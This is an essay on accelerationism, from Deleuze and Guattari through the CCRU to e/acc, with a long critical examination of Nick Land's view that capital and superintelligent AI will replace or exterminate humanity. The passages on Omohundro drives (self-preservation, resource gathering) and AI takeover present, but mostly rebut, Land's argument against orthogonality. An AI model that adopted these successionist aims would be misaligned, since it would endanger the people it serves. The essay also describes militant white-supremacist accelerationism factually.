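# Accelerationism and Visions of Human Extinction by AI

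## What accelerationism means and where it came from

Accelerationism is a family of ideologies whose supporters believe that people should speed up technological and economic change, or that nobody can slow it down. It draws mainly on French philosophy of the early 1970s, and a small group at the University of Warwick in England gave it much of its vocabulary in the 1990s. Since 2022 one version has had a following among American technology investors and engineers, who apply it mainly to artificial intelligence. Accelerationists disagree about what will become of humans. Some expect or welcome human extinction, some want people to master technology together, and some promise abundance while declining to favour biological life over whatever might replace it. The same word also refers to a doctrine of far-right terrorism.

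### Two kinds of feedback

Accelerationist writers take much of their view of change from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field in the 1940s. Its central idea is feedback, in which the output of a process returns to it as an input.

Negative feedback corrects deviations. Suppose a heating and cooling system is set to 20°C and closes half of the remaining gap every ten minutes. If the room starts at 16°C on a cold morning, it warms to 18, then 19, then 19.5. If the afternoon sun heats it to 24°C, it cools to 22, then 21, then 20.5, again approaching 20.

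In positive feedback, a process's output increases its own input, so the process accelerates. In an example from Marx's *Capital* that Deleuze and Guattari quote in *Anti-Oedipus*, an owner advances £100 and gets it back with a surplus of £10. If the owner keeps reinvesting the full amount on the same terms, the next surplus is £11, and the one after that is £12.10. The original £100 grows to about £259 after ten rounds and about £11,700 after fifty.

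The two calculations differ only in their multiplier. Each round multiplies the room's distance from 20 degrees by 0.5 and the owner's capital by 1.1. A disturbance dies away if the multiplier is below one and grows without limit if it is above one. No real owner earns ten per cent forever, and a compound interest calculation is not evidence of how an economy behaves. Much of the dispute over accelerationism is about whether the combined multiplier for technology and markets stays above one, and whether anyone can change it.

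### Deterritorialization and its sources

Gilles Deleuze, a philosopher, and Félix Guattari, a psychoanalyst, published *Anti-Oedipus* in 1972, after the French revolt of May 1968. They called the dissolving of fixed social forms and habits deterritorialization. The clearest case in the book is the labourer at the birth of capitalism. Private owners took over the tools and the soil that peasants had worked, and the families and guilds that had kept people fed broke up. This left the worker "free and naked", with nothing to sell except a capacity for labour. Meanwhile, wealth that had been tied to land and rank became money, which could buy that labour. Capitalism began when these workers and this money came together, and Deleuze and Guattari insist that this might never have happened.

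Reterritorialization, the opposite movement, forms new fixed arrangements. Deleuze and Guattari argue that capitalism does both at once. It breaks up the village, while the state and the market add rules to hold the pieces in place, such as one for wage earners and another for unions.

Accelerationism later took its name from a passage near the end of Deleuze and Guattari's chapter on this history. They ask which path is the revolutionary one. A country might withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised the Third World to do, advice they compare to fascist economic policy. Or it might go further in the direction of the market, since perhaps the flows of money and people "are not yet deterritorialized enough". They describe this second course with a phrase borrowed from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process". In the fragment behind the phrase, Nietzsche argues that one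 should hasten the levelling-down of European humanity, not check it. The collective Obsolete Capitalism complains in *The strong of the future* that most commentators have passed over this origin.

The passage commits Deleuze and Guattari to less than its later fame suggests. It consists largely of questions, and its key sentence begins with "perhaps". In the next section of the book, they warn that it would be a serious error to equate the flows capitalism releases with the wholly unbound flows they call schizophrenic, because capitalism releases flows only as far as it can bind them again. On that reading, going further means going past what capitalism can tolerate, so the passage is an odd one to cite in favour of more capitalism.

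Nick Land, the British philosopher central to accelerationism's later history, tied Deleuze and Guattari's vocabulary to Wiener's. In a passage reproduced in synthetic zerø's *Fanged Noumena* (2019), Land sorts all "machinic processes" into positive feedback, which deterritorializes, and negative feedback, which reterritorializes. In a 2017 introduction reprinted by the website Neon Vagabond, he calls deterritorialization the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about. Land's formula makes each process one or the other, which loses the idea in *Anti-Oedipus* that a single system does both at once.

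Two other texts appear in nearly every account of the movement's ancestry. One is Marx's *On the Question of Free Trade*, a speech to a Brussels audience on 9 January 1848, which gives a reason to support a process one thinks cruel. Nearly the whole speech attacks free trade, which Marx calls the freedom of capital "to crush the worker". He reports that 1,088 cotton spinners worked in 36 Manchester factories in 1829, and that by 1841 there were only 448, tending 53,353 more spindles than the larger number had. Yet in the last lines he votes for free trade because it "hastens the social revolution", partly because workers who can no longer blame tariffs will see who their real opponent is. Marx values speed as a means to that revolution, which the working class has to bring about. He also describes industry as moving through six- or seven-year cycles of prosperity, overproduction, stagnation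 and crisis, rather than accelerating smoothly.

Jean-François Lyotard, another French philosopher, kept the idea that capitalism is destructive but dropped the revolution that was supposed to follow. In a deliberately offensive passage of *Libidinal Economy* (1974), he writes that the English unemployed who went into the mines and foundries enjoyed the ruin of their bodies and the loss of the identity that peasant tradition had made for them. If people desire the process that dissolves them, a critic of capitalism cannot appeal to a true self that capitalism has stolen. But desire seems to have had little to do with what happened to the hand-loom weavers in Marx's speech, who went hungry when the power loom undercut them.

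### From Warwick to Silicon Valley

In May 1995, graduate students ran a conference at Warwick called Virtual Futures. It drew 540 people, nearly twice as many as the year before, as Durham reported in *Cyber seers* (1995). An artist on the programme handed control of his left arm to a machine that gave it 50-volt shocks. One attendee belonged to the Extropians, who expected life to evolve beyond humanity and spread past the solar system. The writer Manuel DeLanda explained Deleuze and Guattari in terms close to the chemist Ilya Prigogine's theory of how a flow of energy can produce ordered structures. The hope for a life after humanity and the appeal to thermodynamics both reappeared in Silicon Valley almost thirty years later.

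The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU, started that October. The fullest early account is *Renegade Academia* (Reynolds, 2009), which the music journalist Simon Reynolds wrote in 1999 after visiting the group. Warwick had intended the unit for Sadie Plant, a theorist of technology and feminism who came from Birmingham with many of her students. Land, then a lecturer in the philosophy department, was her main ally. The members mixed Deleuze and Guattari with chaos theory, cyberpunk novels and jungle, a fast British dance music, and wrote in a form halfway between theory and fiction. Plant left in March 1997, before the paperwork for a proper research centre was complete, and Land directed the unit for its last year at the university. Warwick's head of graduate studies in philosophy told Reynolds that the unit had never officially existed. Land then gave up his post as well, and the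 group carried on from an office above a Body Shop in Leamington Spa, where it spent more and more of its time on number mysticism.

The basic idea predates the unit. Wiener prized negative feedback, which keeps a system steady. In *Cyberpositive*, first presented in 1992, Plant and Land (1994) instead favored positive feedback, especially the tendency of markets to create disorder and upset whoever is in control. Plant explained the mood to Reynolds by referring to Marx's remarks on capitalism sweeping away the past: "Maybe it should sweep away faster." Mark Fisher, another member, added that the group had learned from Lyotard and the film *Blade Runner* to do without the idea of an authentic human essence that capitalism could destroy.

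Judith Williamson, a cultural historian who argued with them in public several times, called this "inevitabilism". She objected that talk of flows leaves out human will and excuses its speakers from moral judgement. Other critics on the left complained that the CCRU had borrowed mathematics suited to natural phenomena and made the free market look like one of them. The group replied that it was not using metaphors, because the same patterns occur in oceans, rocks and societies. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Williamson's objection, because a market can follow the same curve as a chemical reaction and still, unlike the reaction, be changed by a parliament that sets a new tax rate.

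The CCRU faded away in the early 2000s, around the time Land suffered a breakdown. The philosopher Vincent Lê writes in Aeon's *The no-human future* (2026) that Land later moved to Shanghai and became a leading writer of the neo-reactionary right, which is hostile to democracy.

None of these people called themselves accelerationists. The word appears in Roger Zelazny's 1967 science-fiction novel *Lord of Light*, and the British critical theorist Benjamin Noys gave it its present use in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). Noys used it to criticize Deleuze and Guattari, Lyotard, and their contemporary Jean Baudrillard. According to the definition Alex Williams quoted in e-flux (2013), such thinkers want to crash through the barriers of capitalism by turning it against itself, which is an exotic kind of *politique du pire*, the politics of making things worse.

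Admirers of the thinkers criticized as accelerationist then adopted the label. An anthology of Land's writings appeared in 2011. In May 2013 Williams and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto that claimed the word for the left, and the following year a reader edited by Maya B. Kronic and Armen Avanessian gave it an intellectual lineage. ArtReview's *#Accelerate* (2014) attributed accelerationism's appeal to the state of the left at the time, which seemed capable only of "backward-looking nostalgia". Noys responded the same year with a critical history, *Malign Velocities*.

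Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, had a different origin. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and several replies asked what it was. Within two years, prominent investors, including Marc Andreessen, had embraced e/acc.

By then the left-wing movement had gone quiet. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, a November 2025 preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities*, Noys (2025) asks, "Why kick the corpse of accelerationism?", though he calls the rumours of its death exaggerated. He argues that accelerationists were right to attack the left's fear of technology but merely inverted it, treating technology as a mythic force to merge with and neglecting the old question of who controls it. He finds right-wing accelerationism strong and persistent, and points out that the arguments over large language models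 are again about machines replacing humans and about who controls the machines.

Whether accelerationism is still alive depends a good deal on the definition. Noys defines it as a cultural movement that embraces technology to break through to a *post*capitalist future. Few people still hold that view. Supporters of e/acc do not want to leave capitalism behind, so on a strict reading e/acc would not count, although Noys discusses it as a reappearance of accelerationism. On a broader definition, which requires only the speeding-up, accelerationism is still fairly active. Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* describes Land as back in the spotlight in the San Francisco Bay Area. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a long polemic against Land's "afterlife", appeared six weeks after Noys's preface.

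### The strands

Right-accelerationism, Land's later position, favours unrestrained capitalism and rejects equality and democracy. Unconditional accelerationists (u/acc) think no political programme, right or left, can steer the process. Left-accelerationists want to take over the technology that capitalism has built and develop it for common ends. Prometheanism is close to left-accelerationism and holds that there are no predetermined limits on how people may remake themselves and the world.

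E/acc urges the fastest possible progress in technology, above all in AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded with defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which would speed up the technologies that favour defence and decentralization over attack and central power. Successionism is the view that AI should take humanity's place, or may rightly do so. Successionists need not care much about speed, but their view overlaps with several of the other strands, some of which imply the same conclusion without stating it openly.

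### Three meanings of one word

In all of these strands, accelerationism is about speeding up technology, or technology and markets together. People often confuse this with a second meaning, which is making capitalism worse so that its victims will revolt. Marx's speech comes near to that idea, and Noys built it into his original definition, but the main strands don't fit it well. Land came to expect no revolution, left-accelerationists want to use what capitalism has built rather than deepen the misery, and e/acc's supporters think capitalism makes life better. The confusion arose because a critic named the movement and its members then redefined the name.

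The third meaning is militant accelerationism, a white-supremacist doctrine that calls for violence to make society collapse so that an all-white state can follow. American neo-Nazis, among them Joseph Tommasi and James Mason, advocated the doctrine from the 1970s, before it had this name, and online groups revived Mason's writings in the 2010s. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to "accelerationism". When Australia raised its terrorism threat level in August 2024, the head of its security agency named accelerationists among the threats and explained, as Lê recounts in Aeon, that they want the present order to fall so that they can restore "what they believe is the rightful order".

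The word probably reached these groups through Land's neo-reactionary writing, which circulated on the same fringes of the internet as the alt-right. They either picked up their enthusiasm for collapse along with the word or already had it. Noys compares the attacks to the "strategy of tension" in 1970s Italy, where the far right used violence to destabilize the country and encourage authoritarian rule. The doctrine's followers hope that each attack will provoke the next, which is a kind of feedback loop, but the doctrine includes no claim about where machines or markets are heading. Its followers treat technology as a means of spreading propaganda or, in the case of power grids, as a target for sabotage. Their goal is a closed and racially fixed order, which in Deleuze and Guattari's terms is a very pure case of reterritorialization. The arguments for and against speeding up AI neither support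 this doctrine nor depend on it.

Speed alone is a poor way to distinguish the strands of accelerationism that concern technology, because people who agree about the pace can want opposite outcomes. Four questions distinguish them better. The first is whether humanity survives. The second is whether voters, owners, engineers, the machines or nobody decides what happens. The third is who dominates whom, since humanity could survive under the rule of machines or of the few people who own them. The fourth is whether the strand allows for cooperation between humans and machines or only for one side to win.

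## Nick Land's argument that runaway capital will end humanity

Nick Land thinks humanity will not survive. He worked out his reasons in essays of the 1990s, collected in *Fanged Noumena*, but never set them out in order. The essays owe as much to *Blade Runner* and *Terminator* as to philosophy, and one casts the reader as a fugitive in Los Angeles who has just shot three of the police who hunt artificial intelligences. Still, much the same argument runs through *Circuitries* (1992), *Machinic Desire* (1993) and *Meltdown* (1994), and Land returned to it twenty years later in a calmer style.

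Land argues that capitalism is a positive feedback circuit, so it speeds itself up. The circuit works like an intelligence and selects for more intelligence. Human institutions act as a brake on it, but the brake is failing. As a result, he argues, thinking passes from people to machines and the human form dissolves.

### A circuit that redesigns itself

Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) describes a loop between commerce and industry, in which factories make goods to sell and sales pay for better factories. Land argues that the loop has no purpose beyond its own growth and that mankind is its "temporary host, not its master". *Teleoplexy* (2014) takes the underlying idea from Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, an Austrian economist who traced capital to the decision to consume less now and make better tools. A fisher who spends a week knotting a net eats less that week,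 catches more afterwards, and soon has time to build a boat. Saving and toolmaking are a single act in this example, which is why Land treats economics and technology as one process.

Runaway processes usually burn out, and Land concedes in *Teleoplexy* that explosions last only in very unusual cases. He answers this objection in *Circuitries* by dividing positive feedback into two kinds. A short-range runaway inflates one quantity until the system collapses, as in a speculative bubble. A long-range runaway redesigns itself as it grows, so a limit on one kind of growth sets off a different kind. Land complains that Wiener's successors noticed only the short-range kind and concluded that positive feedback always ends in destruction.

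This argument has some merit. When English ironmasters ran short of charcoal in the eighteenth century, they learned to smelt with coke, and output rose. But overcoming one shortage doesn't guarantee overcoming the next, and Land's examples of long-range runaway are weak. He cites Nietzsche's will to power, Freud's death drive, and Prigogine's dissipative structures. Only Prigogine's come from natural science, and they fit badly. A convection cell in a heated pan keeps its shape without escalating while heat flows through it, and disappears when someone turns off the stove.

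In *Meltdown*, Land dates modernity's successive thresholds to 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. He doesn't explain the dates, but each gap is half the one before: 256 years, then 128, then 64, and so on. If the halving continued forever, the gaps would add up to 512 years, so infinitely many thresholds would fit in before 2012. Maya B. Kronic and Ray Brassier, the editors of *Fanged Noumena*, give 2012 as the year in which Land's circuit was due to reach infinite density.

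Ordinary compounding never reaches infinity by any finite date. The capital in Marx's example, growing at ten per cent a round, doubles about every seven rounds however large it gets. Land's series requires the growth rate itself to rise with the size of the capital: ten per cent on £100, twenty on £200, forty on £400. Each doubling then takes about half as long as the last. Positive feedback alone is therefore not enough for Land, who also needs something in the loop that keeps raising the growth rate. His candidate is intelligence, since a cleverer machine might design a still cleverer one. Even then, a curve that reaches infinity on a given date is mainly evidence that the formula will stop applying before that date, and Land's date, 2012, has passed.

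*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article on Land in a Lithuanian journal, sets the climate crisis against his vision of a technological singularity. The crisis is a serious problem for Land because, if warming wrecks the economy that causes it, capitalism will turn out to have been a short-range runaway. His best reply is that expensive energy and failing harvests raise the reward for new technology, so the circuit redesigns itself again, as it did when ironmakers switched to coke. That may happen, but nothing in his theory shows that it must.

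Land also weakens his premise by protecting it from counterexamples. In the 2017 introduction, he writes that anything able to keep feeding social acceleration will necessarily be capital. By this rule, even a state laboratory with no shareholders or profits would count as capital if it sped up technology for decades. This makes the premise true by definition, so we can no longer learn anything about markets from it.

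### Why Land calls capital intelligent

In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê explains the mechanism more clearly than Land usually does. Competition forces producers to put most of their profits into better methods of production, because those who spend the money on themselves fall behind. Producers try many methods at once, lower costs and higher profits show which ones worked, and the winners get the money for the next round. On this account, the market functions as a system of search, memory and error correction, and it can find solutions that none of its participants understands.

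The Austrian economists from whom Lê and Land borrow here disagree about what follows. Friedrich Hayek described markets as orders that emerge without anyone planning them, and Land says Hayek's instincts are closest to his own. Lê points out that Ludwig von Mises refused to regard the market as an autonomous machine and traced everything it does to individuals' decisions. Land's argument requires more than Hayek's account, because an unplanned order may still depend on people at every point.

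Land coined the word "teleoplexy" for a reversal of means and ends that he calls indistinguishable from intelligence. People build tools to serve their purposes, but he thinks that in a competitive economy, improving the tools becomes the purpose that everything else serves. Finance extends this reversal, because the price of a share includes a forecast of products that don't exist yet, so expectations about a future factory can affect where steel and labour go today. *Machinic Desire* claims that the history of capitalism is an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from its enemy's resources. Read soberly, the claim is that forecasts affect the present, which doesn't require anything to travel backwards in time. But forecasts can be wrong, and investors in canals, airships and supersonic airliners have all relied on forecasts that failed.

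The Lithuanian article objects that Land's singularity is teleological, meaning that he explains the process by the end it is supposed to reach. *Teleoplexy* offers a possible reply by describing a purpose that emerges from a blind process, as eyes emerge from natural selection. This explains how capitalism could have a direction, but it doesn't establish that the direction is toward machine intelligence. Natural selection has produced eyes many times but large brains very rarely, and bacteria thrive without either. Markets likewise reward whatever sells. Land himself writes in *Machinic Desire* that capitalism spreads through addiction and "epidemic consumerism", and a market driven by cravings will reward companies for making slot machines as readily as for developing artificial intelligence.

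That objection had more force in 1993 than it has now. Aeon mentions the Stargate Project, which aims to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029, and investment on that scale suggests that the market for intelligence is a major one. It is less clear that capital drove this investment, because President Trump announced the project and his government could have refused it.

In *Meltdown*, Land describes how industry gradually takes over human work. Workers first operate pedals and levers, then keep time with a production line, then wear sensors that record their smallest movements. At every stage, employers divide a job into simpler functions that machines can later perform separately. Land writes that capital keeps its human features only as "a symptom of underdevelopment".

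*The Ecstasy of Acceleration* grants that Land's argument follows real tendencies of capitalism but doubts that capital can detach itself from human subjectivity, because someone has to want the goods. Land could answer that firms already sell a great deal to other firms, and that even the rich have stopped consuming in any ordinary sense. He describes someone trying to double a $10 billion fortune as a mechanism for expanding capital. He adds that human ownership of finance has become as empty a formality as democratic sovereignty. That overstates the case, because an owner who never intervenes can still sell the company, dismiss its managers or switch off its servers.

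### The brake

In *Teleoplexy*, Land predicts that modern societies will be concerned above all with the "controlled explosion", which he takes to be the real meaning of governance and regulation. In his view, central banks, welfare policy and the balance of power between states all act as thermostats. So does the usual humanist question of what kind of future we want, because it assumes that the process should be accountable to somebody. Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, quotes a similar thought from Land's early book *The Thirst for Annihilation*, that capitalism has never existed as a finished system because political intervention has always restrained competition.

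Land's best account of why the brake might fail comes in his conversation with Lê. The city states of northern Italy could never agree among themselves, so a military engineer whom one city turned away could go to the next. Even if every city preferred a world without cannon, each would buy them, because a city that refused while its neighbours bought would lose its walls. Land holds that capitalism began by exploiting such failures of coordination and still does. This explanation, probably the most useful part of the whole argument, doesn't require capital to be intelligent, or to be anything more than a race that no one can leave on their own.

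In the 2017 introduction, Land adds that the time available for decisions is shrinking. He compares the collapse of decision-making and the explosion of technology to parts of a single device, a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic explosion crushes the fusion fuel until it ignites. For example, if a parliament needs three years to pass a law and the technology in question doubles in power every three years, the technology will be twice as powerful when the law passes as it was when debate began. If it doubles every six months, it will be 64 times as powerful. Land thinks that by then it would take too long to do anything.

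But slow institutions can set up safeguards that act quickly. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage, under rules that regulators considered and approved years before the crash. Land's argument therefore counts much more against improvised responses than against rules adopted in advance.

There is a deeper difficulty, and Land has come close to stating it himself. He tells Lê that property as we know it exists by permission of a political authority, and that libertarians go wrong when they describe a market as if politics could be left out. If that is right, governments belong to the engine as well as the brake. Courts enforce the contracts, police guard the warehouses, and a central bank that restrains a boom also rescues the banks afterwards. Taking these institutions away would not leave a purer capitalism running at full speed. (Land's own solution,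 a state organized as a corporation, belongs to his politics.)

He also admits that capitalism has been held back before. Imperial China, he says, was "stupendously good" at stopping it, and a China without rivals might contain it again. For years he and other neo-reactionary writers despaired because politics seemed to be destroying capitalism in the West. He now considers that despair somewhat exaggerated, partly because we have large language models. These statements are surprising because he wrote in *Circuitries* that if we think the process can be stopped, "we are even more stupid than we seem".

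Lê tries to reconcile the two. He suggests that humanity is on a track it can't leave and that politics determines only how fast it moves. Land agrees and compares the problem to Calvinism, in which God has settled everything but believers must still act. The plan might fail when seen from inside history, but Land says this is nonsense from God's perspective, which he thinks is the stronger one.

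There is reason to doubt that this rescues the prediction. Lê describes containment as the extreme case of slowing down, so capitalism's speed can presumably fall to near zero. If it stayed there permanently, humanity would be in no danger from the predicted end. Reza Negarestani, a philosopher who defends a rationalist alternative to Land, charges in Triple Ampersand that positions like this one immunize themselves against reasons. The appeal to providence is a fair example, because anyone who accepts it can take capitalism's advance as a sign that the plan is working and five centuries of containment by governments as only a delay.

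### Keeping one half of Deleuze and Guattari

Land came to treat social order as something outside capital that holds it back, but his early essay *Kant, Capital, and the Prohibition of Incest* (winter 1988–89) described capitalism itself as a compromise, according to Kronic and Brassier. Trade and migration dissolve tribes, families and nations, yet capital relies on those same divisions to keep cheap labour at a distance. Land's model was apartheid, which forced Black South Africans into the labour market and kept them out of the city. He hoped that a militant feminism would break the compromise. Capitalism here both breaks down social divisions (deterritorializes) and restores them (reterritorializes), as it does in *Anti-Oedipus*.

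In *Making it with Death* (1993), Land abandons his earlier compromise and attacks *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), Deleuze and Guattari's sequel to *Anti-Oedipus*, for warning against dismantling the structures of life too quickly. Deleuze and Guattari had come to see Nazism as fundamentally suicidal, a war machine that would destroy its own people rather than stop. Land paraphrases their lesson as "if you don't obey daddy you'll become a Nazi". He replies that Nazism was a cult of rigid order, which worshipped its leader, tied peasants to the soil and policed sex, and that nobody becomes a Nazi by letting go. Land is right that Nazism was rigid, but rigidity does not easily explain why Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own infrastructure in March 1945.

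Kronic and Brassier point out that Land denies that deterritorialization has to preserve the minimum of stability that cells, organisms or societies need in order to exist. Many readers of Deleuze and Guattari assume instead that every deterritorialization brings some compensating reterritorialization. Land's whole argument depends on rejecting that assumption. If capitalism produces new families, borders and regulations as it destroys old ones, then speeding it up increases both the creation and the destruction, and the process has no obvious endpoint. Land reaches the end of humanity by treating these structures as only external restraints on capital, which can fail and leave nothing except acceleration.

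Mark Fisher, his former colleague in the CCRU, centred his criticism on this in his 2012 talk *Terminator vs Avatar*. Fisher argued that capitalism can't discard its human face, because it needs old customs and identities to contain the forces it releases. He added that actual capitalism consists largely of near-monopolies, which suppress the competition that Land admires. Land's best reply is the remark about underdevelopment, that capital has needed a human face so far because machines could not yet do without us. Capital may stop needing one, and better AI makes that more likely, but this is a prediction, while Fisher could cite the whole history of capitalism.

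When Lê raises the matter in their conversation, Land says that Deleuze and Guattari have "absolutely zero authority" for him and that their reservations are France's problem. A theory of capitalism can misread *Anti-Oedipus* and still be true, but dismissing Deleuze and Guattari doesn't answer their question of whether capitalism dissolves more than it rebuilds.

Kronic and Brassier, who admire Land, raise another objection. In the later 1990s, Land came to see structure as a kind of wound that runs through all matter, down to cells and rocks. They ask why, if so, capitalism alone among the things on Earth should have the power to undo it. Land doesn't seem to have answered.

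### From obsolete to extinct

If all of Land's premises are true, humans will become obsolete. He writes in *Circuitries* that "human brains are to thinking what mediaeval villages were to engineering", cramped places where an activity began before moving elsewhere. His 1992 forecast that artificial intelligence would overtake biological intelligence within a few decades looks much more plausible today than the dates in *Meltdown*.

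The comparison with medieval villages is a poor fit for human extinction, though. Many of those villages still exist even though engineering left them, and people can likewise go on living, perhaps in comfort, after losing their place as the best thinkers on Earth. *Meltdown* predicts much more than that loss, describing the biosphere dissolving into the technosphere and declaring that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

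*Machinic Desire* offers an analogy that might fill the gap. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In his account, some crystals happened to build organic molecules that helped them copy themselves. The molecules gradually took over the copying, became DNA, and no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended the story to the present, with humans as the clay and machines as the new replicators, and Land enthusiastically adopts this version.

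Cairns-Smith's hypothesis remains speculative. Even if it is true, it shows less than Land wants, because clay lost its role in heredity but did not die out, and it is still one of the most common materials on the planet. The success of intelligent machines would kill us only if their goals required something we need, such as land, energy or the atoms in our bodies, and gave them no reason to leave it alone.

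### Does intelligence have a goal of its own?

Most researchers who worry about superintelligence accept the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might have the goal of curing malaria, proving theorems or covering the Earth in paper clips, and its intelligence alone won't change that goal.

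Land rejects this in his blog post *Against Orthogonality*, the main passage of which Pollack reproduces in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. He starts from an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that his opponents accept. Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself, gather resources, and become more efficient and inventive, because these help with nearly everything. Land then claims that such drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". In nature, he says, every final value started as a useful means and grew until it became an end in itself. He concludes that an intelligence that seriously pursues anything will pursue more intelligence.

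Urbanomic's *Artificial Will* draws on Nietzsche to give the argument a philosophical form. Every goal requires means, such as resources, creativity and better thinking, so every intelligence must seek them, whatever else it seeks. The chapter concludes that acquiring means, which Nietzsche called power, is the true end of intelligence. It uses this argument against Bostrom and also against Negarestani, who thinks that a real intelligence would keep revising its own goals. According to the chapter, both separate what is from what ought to be so sharply that they miss the drives every intelligence shares.

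The standard reply is that Land's conclusion doesn't follow. Every driver needs fuel, but that doesn't make the petrol station every driver's true destination. The orthogonality view included Omohundro's drives from the start. The drives explain why machines with very different goals would behave alike for a while, but they don't determine what each machine will do with the resources once it has them. The history of our values doesn't change this. People enjoy sweet food because sugar once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but learning this doesn't make them eat for the sake of reproduction.

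Land's stronger argument concerns competition. An AI devoted entirely to improving itself should outgrow one that spends part of its effort on looking after people. If many AIs compete with nothing to restrain them, only the self-improvers may remain. But this wouldn't refute orthogonality, which is a claim about which minds are possible, not about which would win such a contest. The handicap of caring about people may also be small. A patient machine that cared about them would see that it had to grow first to protect them later, and it could compete just as hard in the meantime. Its concern for people would handicap it most if the contest never ended, or if protecting them along the way used up resources that its rivals put into growth.

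Pollack, a conservative blogger, objects on different grounds. He argues that Land can't know that nature contains no higher purpose. And if it contains none, nothing obliges anyone to value intelligence above everything else, so Pollack is free to prefer human happiness. He defends the human priorities that Land dismisses as "monkey business".

Neither side expects a superintelligence to be kind by nature. If orthogonality is true, somebody could still build a powerful machine that cares about human beings, though this will not happen by default. In Land's view, the attempt is pointless because the machine will either stop caring or lose to a rival that never did. His rejection of orthogonality is therefore the step that leads from human obsolescence to extinction, and it is the least secure step in his argument.

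### What Land wants from extinction

Land clearly predicts the end of humanity, but readers often can't tell whether he is warning them, cheering, or doing something else. In his essays, "the end of humanity" covers several outcomes, only some of which would kill anyone. Sometimes machines replace people. Elsewhere workers become cyborgs, or drugs, implants and genetic engineering alter the body until the word "human" no longer applies.

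Lê argues in Aeon that extinction serves a philosophical purpose for Land, because the certainty of our death refutes our persistent belief that the universe revolves around us. In Lê's account, Land thought around 1988 that a revolt against capitalism would best expose this vanity. By 1993 he had reversed his politics, having decided that capitalism was exposing it more thoroughly, since a coming superintelligence would show how accidental and limited our own minds are.

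Kronic and Brassier trace the same purpose to Land's disagreement with Immanuel Kant. Kant held that we know things only as they appear to us, after the human mind has arranged them in space, time and relations of cause and effect. Land regarded this arrangement as a prison and wanted contact with whatever lies outside it. Death interested him because it removes the arrangement. He thought of Freud's death drive as a tendency of energy to disperse regardless of human concerns, as a river flows to the sea, and insisted that it is not a wish to die.

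It is hard to see how humans could learn what reality is like if the human point of view must disappear first. A machine's view would also be limited, though in different ways, because it receives the world through particular sensors and sorts it by particular methods. Land therefore couldn't solve the problem by saying that machines will have the knowledge instead. The lesson in humility that Lê describes requires only that we *think* about extinction, and Darwin and Copernicus already taught something similar.

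Land also writes about humanity's end with clear enjoyment, and in *Circuitries* he calls humanity a "loathsome dream". The critic Steven Shaviro, in *No Speed Limit* (2015), compared his attitude to Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages come to side with their captor. This diagnosis does not refute Land's predictions, but it does help explain why he endorses the outcome, since none of his premises implies that it is good.

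Lê says in the interview that people constantly ask Land whether he is *for* all this, and that Land dismisses the question as beside the point. Land agrees ("Totally"). Yet in the same conversation he says that he loves Deleuze and Guattari insofar as they are accelerationists, greets communists who want to speed up capitalism as brothers, and judges Chinese supremacy a bad outcome "from the point of view of capital escapology". These remarks express a preference as well as a prediction. The fairest summary is that Land predicts the end of humanity, uses the thought of it to attack human self-importance, and also takes capital's side without giving a separate argument for doing so.

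Whether he has always done so is less certain. In *On Nick Land* (Verso Books, 2017), the theorist McKenzie Wark declines to treat his later positions as implicit in his work from the beginning, since a writer's thinking can go different ways at many points. Lê finds more continuity. Kronic and Brassier are in between. They think that Land meant what he wrote, that his attempt to escape the human condition through numbers, voodoo and dance music was a genuine experiment, and that it failed. By 2010 he was writing a guidebook to the Shanghai World Expo, which he praised as the largest single event in world history.

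### Unconditional accelerationism

In 2017 Land announced that accelerationism had passed to a new generation of writers, most of whom met on Twitter. They called themselves unconditional accelerationists because they attached no political condition to the process, whether a free market or a socialist plan. The best known were Vincent Garton and Edmund Berger.

Unconditional accelerationists claim that no action can direct the process. Steering it would require the ability to predict its response and a fixed position from which to act, and they deny that anyone has either. In their view, every law, strike or investment becomes another input to a system too complicated to forecast, and the system's response changes the situation that the plan was meant for. Berger also argued that steering requires a movement able to act as one, and that modern technology and markets keep breaking such movements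 apart. Garton called the resulting attitude "antipraxis", under which people may do whatever they like, provided they give up the idea that it will set the course of history.

This is a sensible warning against grand plans, but people have sometimes changed the course of technology on purpose, which counts against it as a universal claim. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers developed substitutes, production of the old chemicals collapsed, and the ozone layer began to recover. Garton could reply that this changed one product and left the larger process running. But if he dismisses every success as too small, he needs to say how large one would have to be. Land's own example, in which imperial China held back capitalism for centuries, is about as large as a success could be.

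If nobody can control the process, trying to speed it up is also pointless, and a manifesto for acceleration is as futile as one against it. Garton and Berger more or less accept this, so they are accelerationists only in the sense that they believe the process can't be restrained. Land accepts it less consistently, since he still takes a side and has put a good deal of effort into arguing for it.

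## Left-accelerationism and the collective control of technology

Left-accelerationists agree with Land that capitalism has released enormous technological forces, but they think people can and should steer them. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams set out this position in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, published by Critical Legal Thinking in 2013. They wrote it five years after the financial crisis, when governments were cutting public spending and the Occupy protests had ended. They argue that the machines developed under capitalism could free people from most work but won't while capitalism lasts, so people should take them over and plan their development together.

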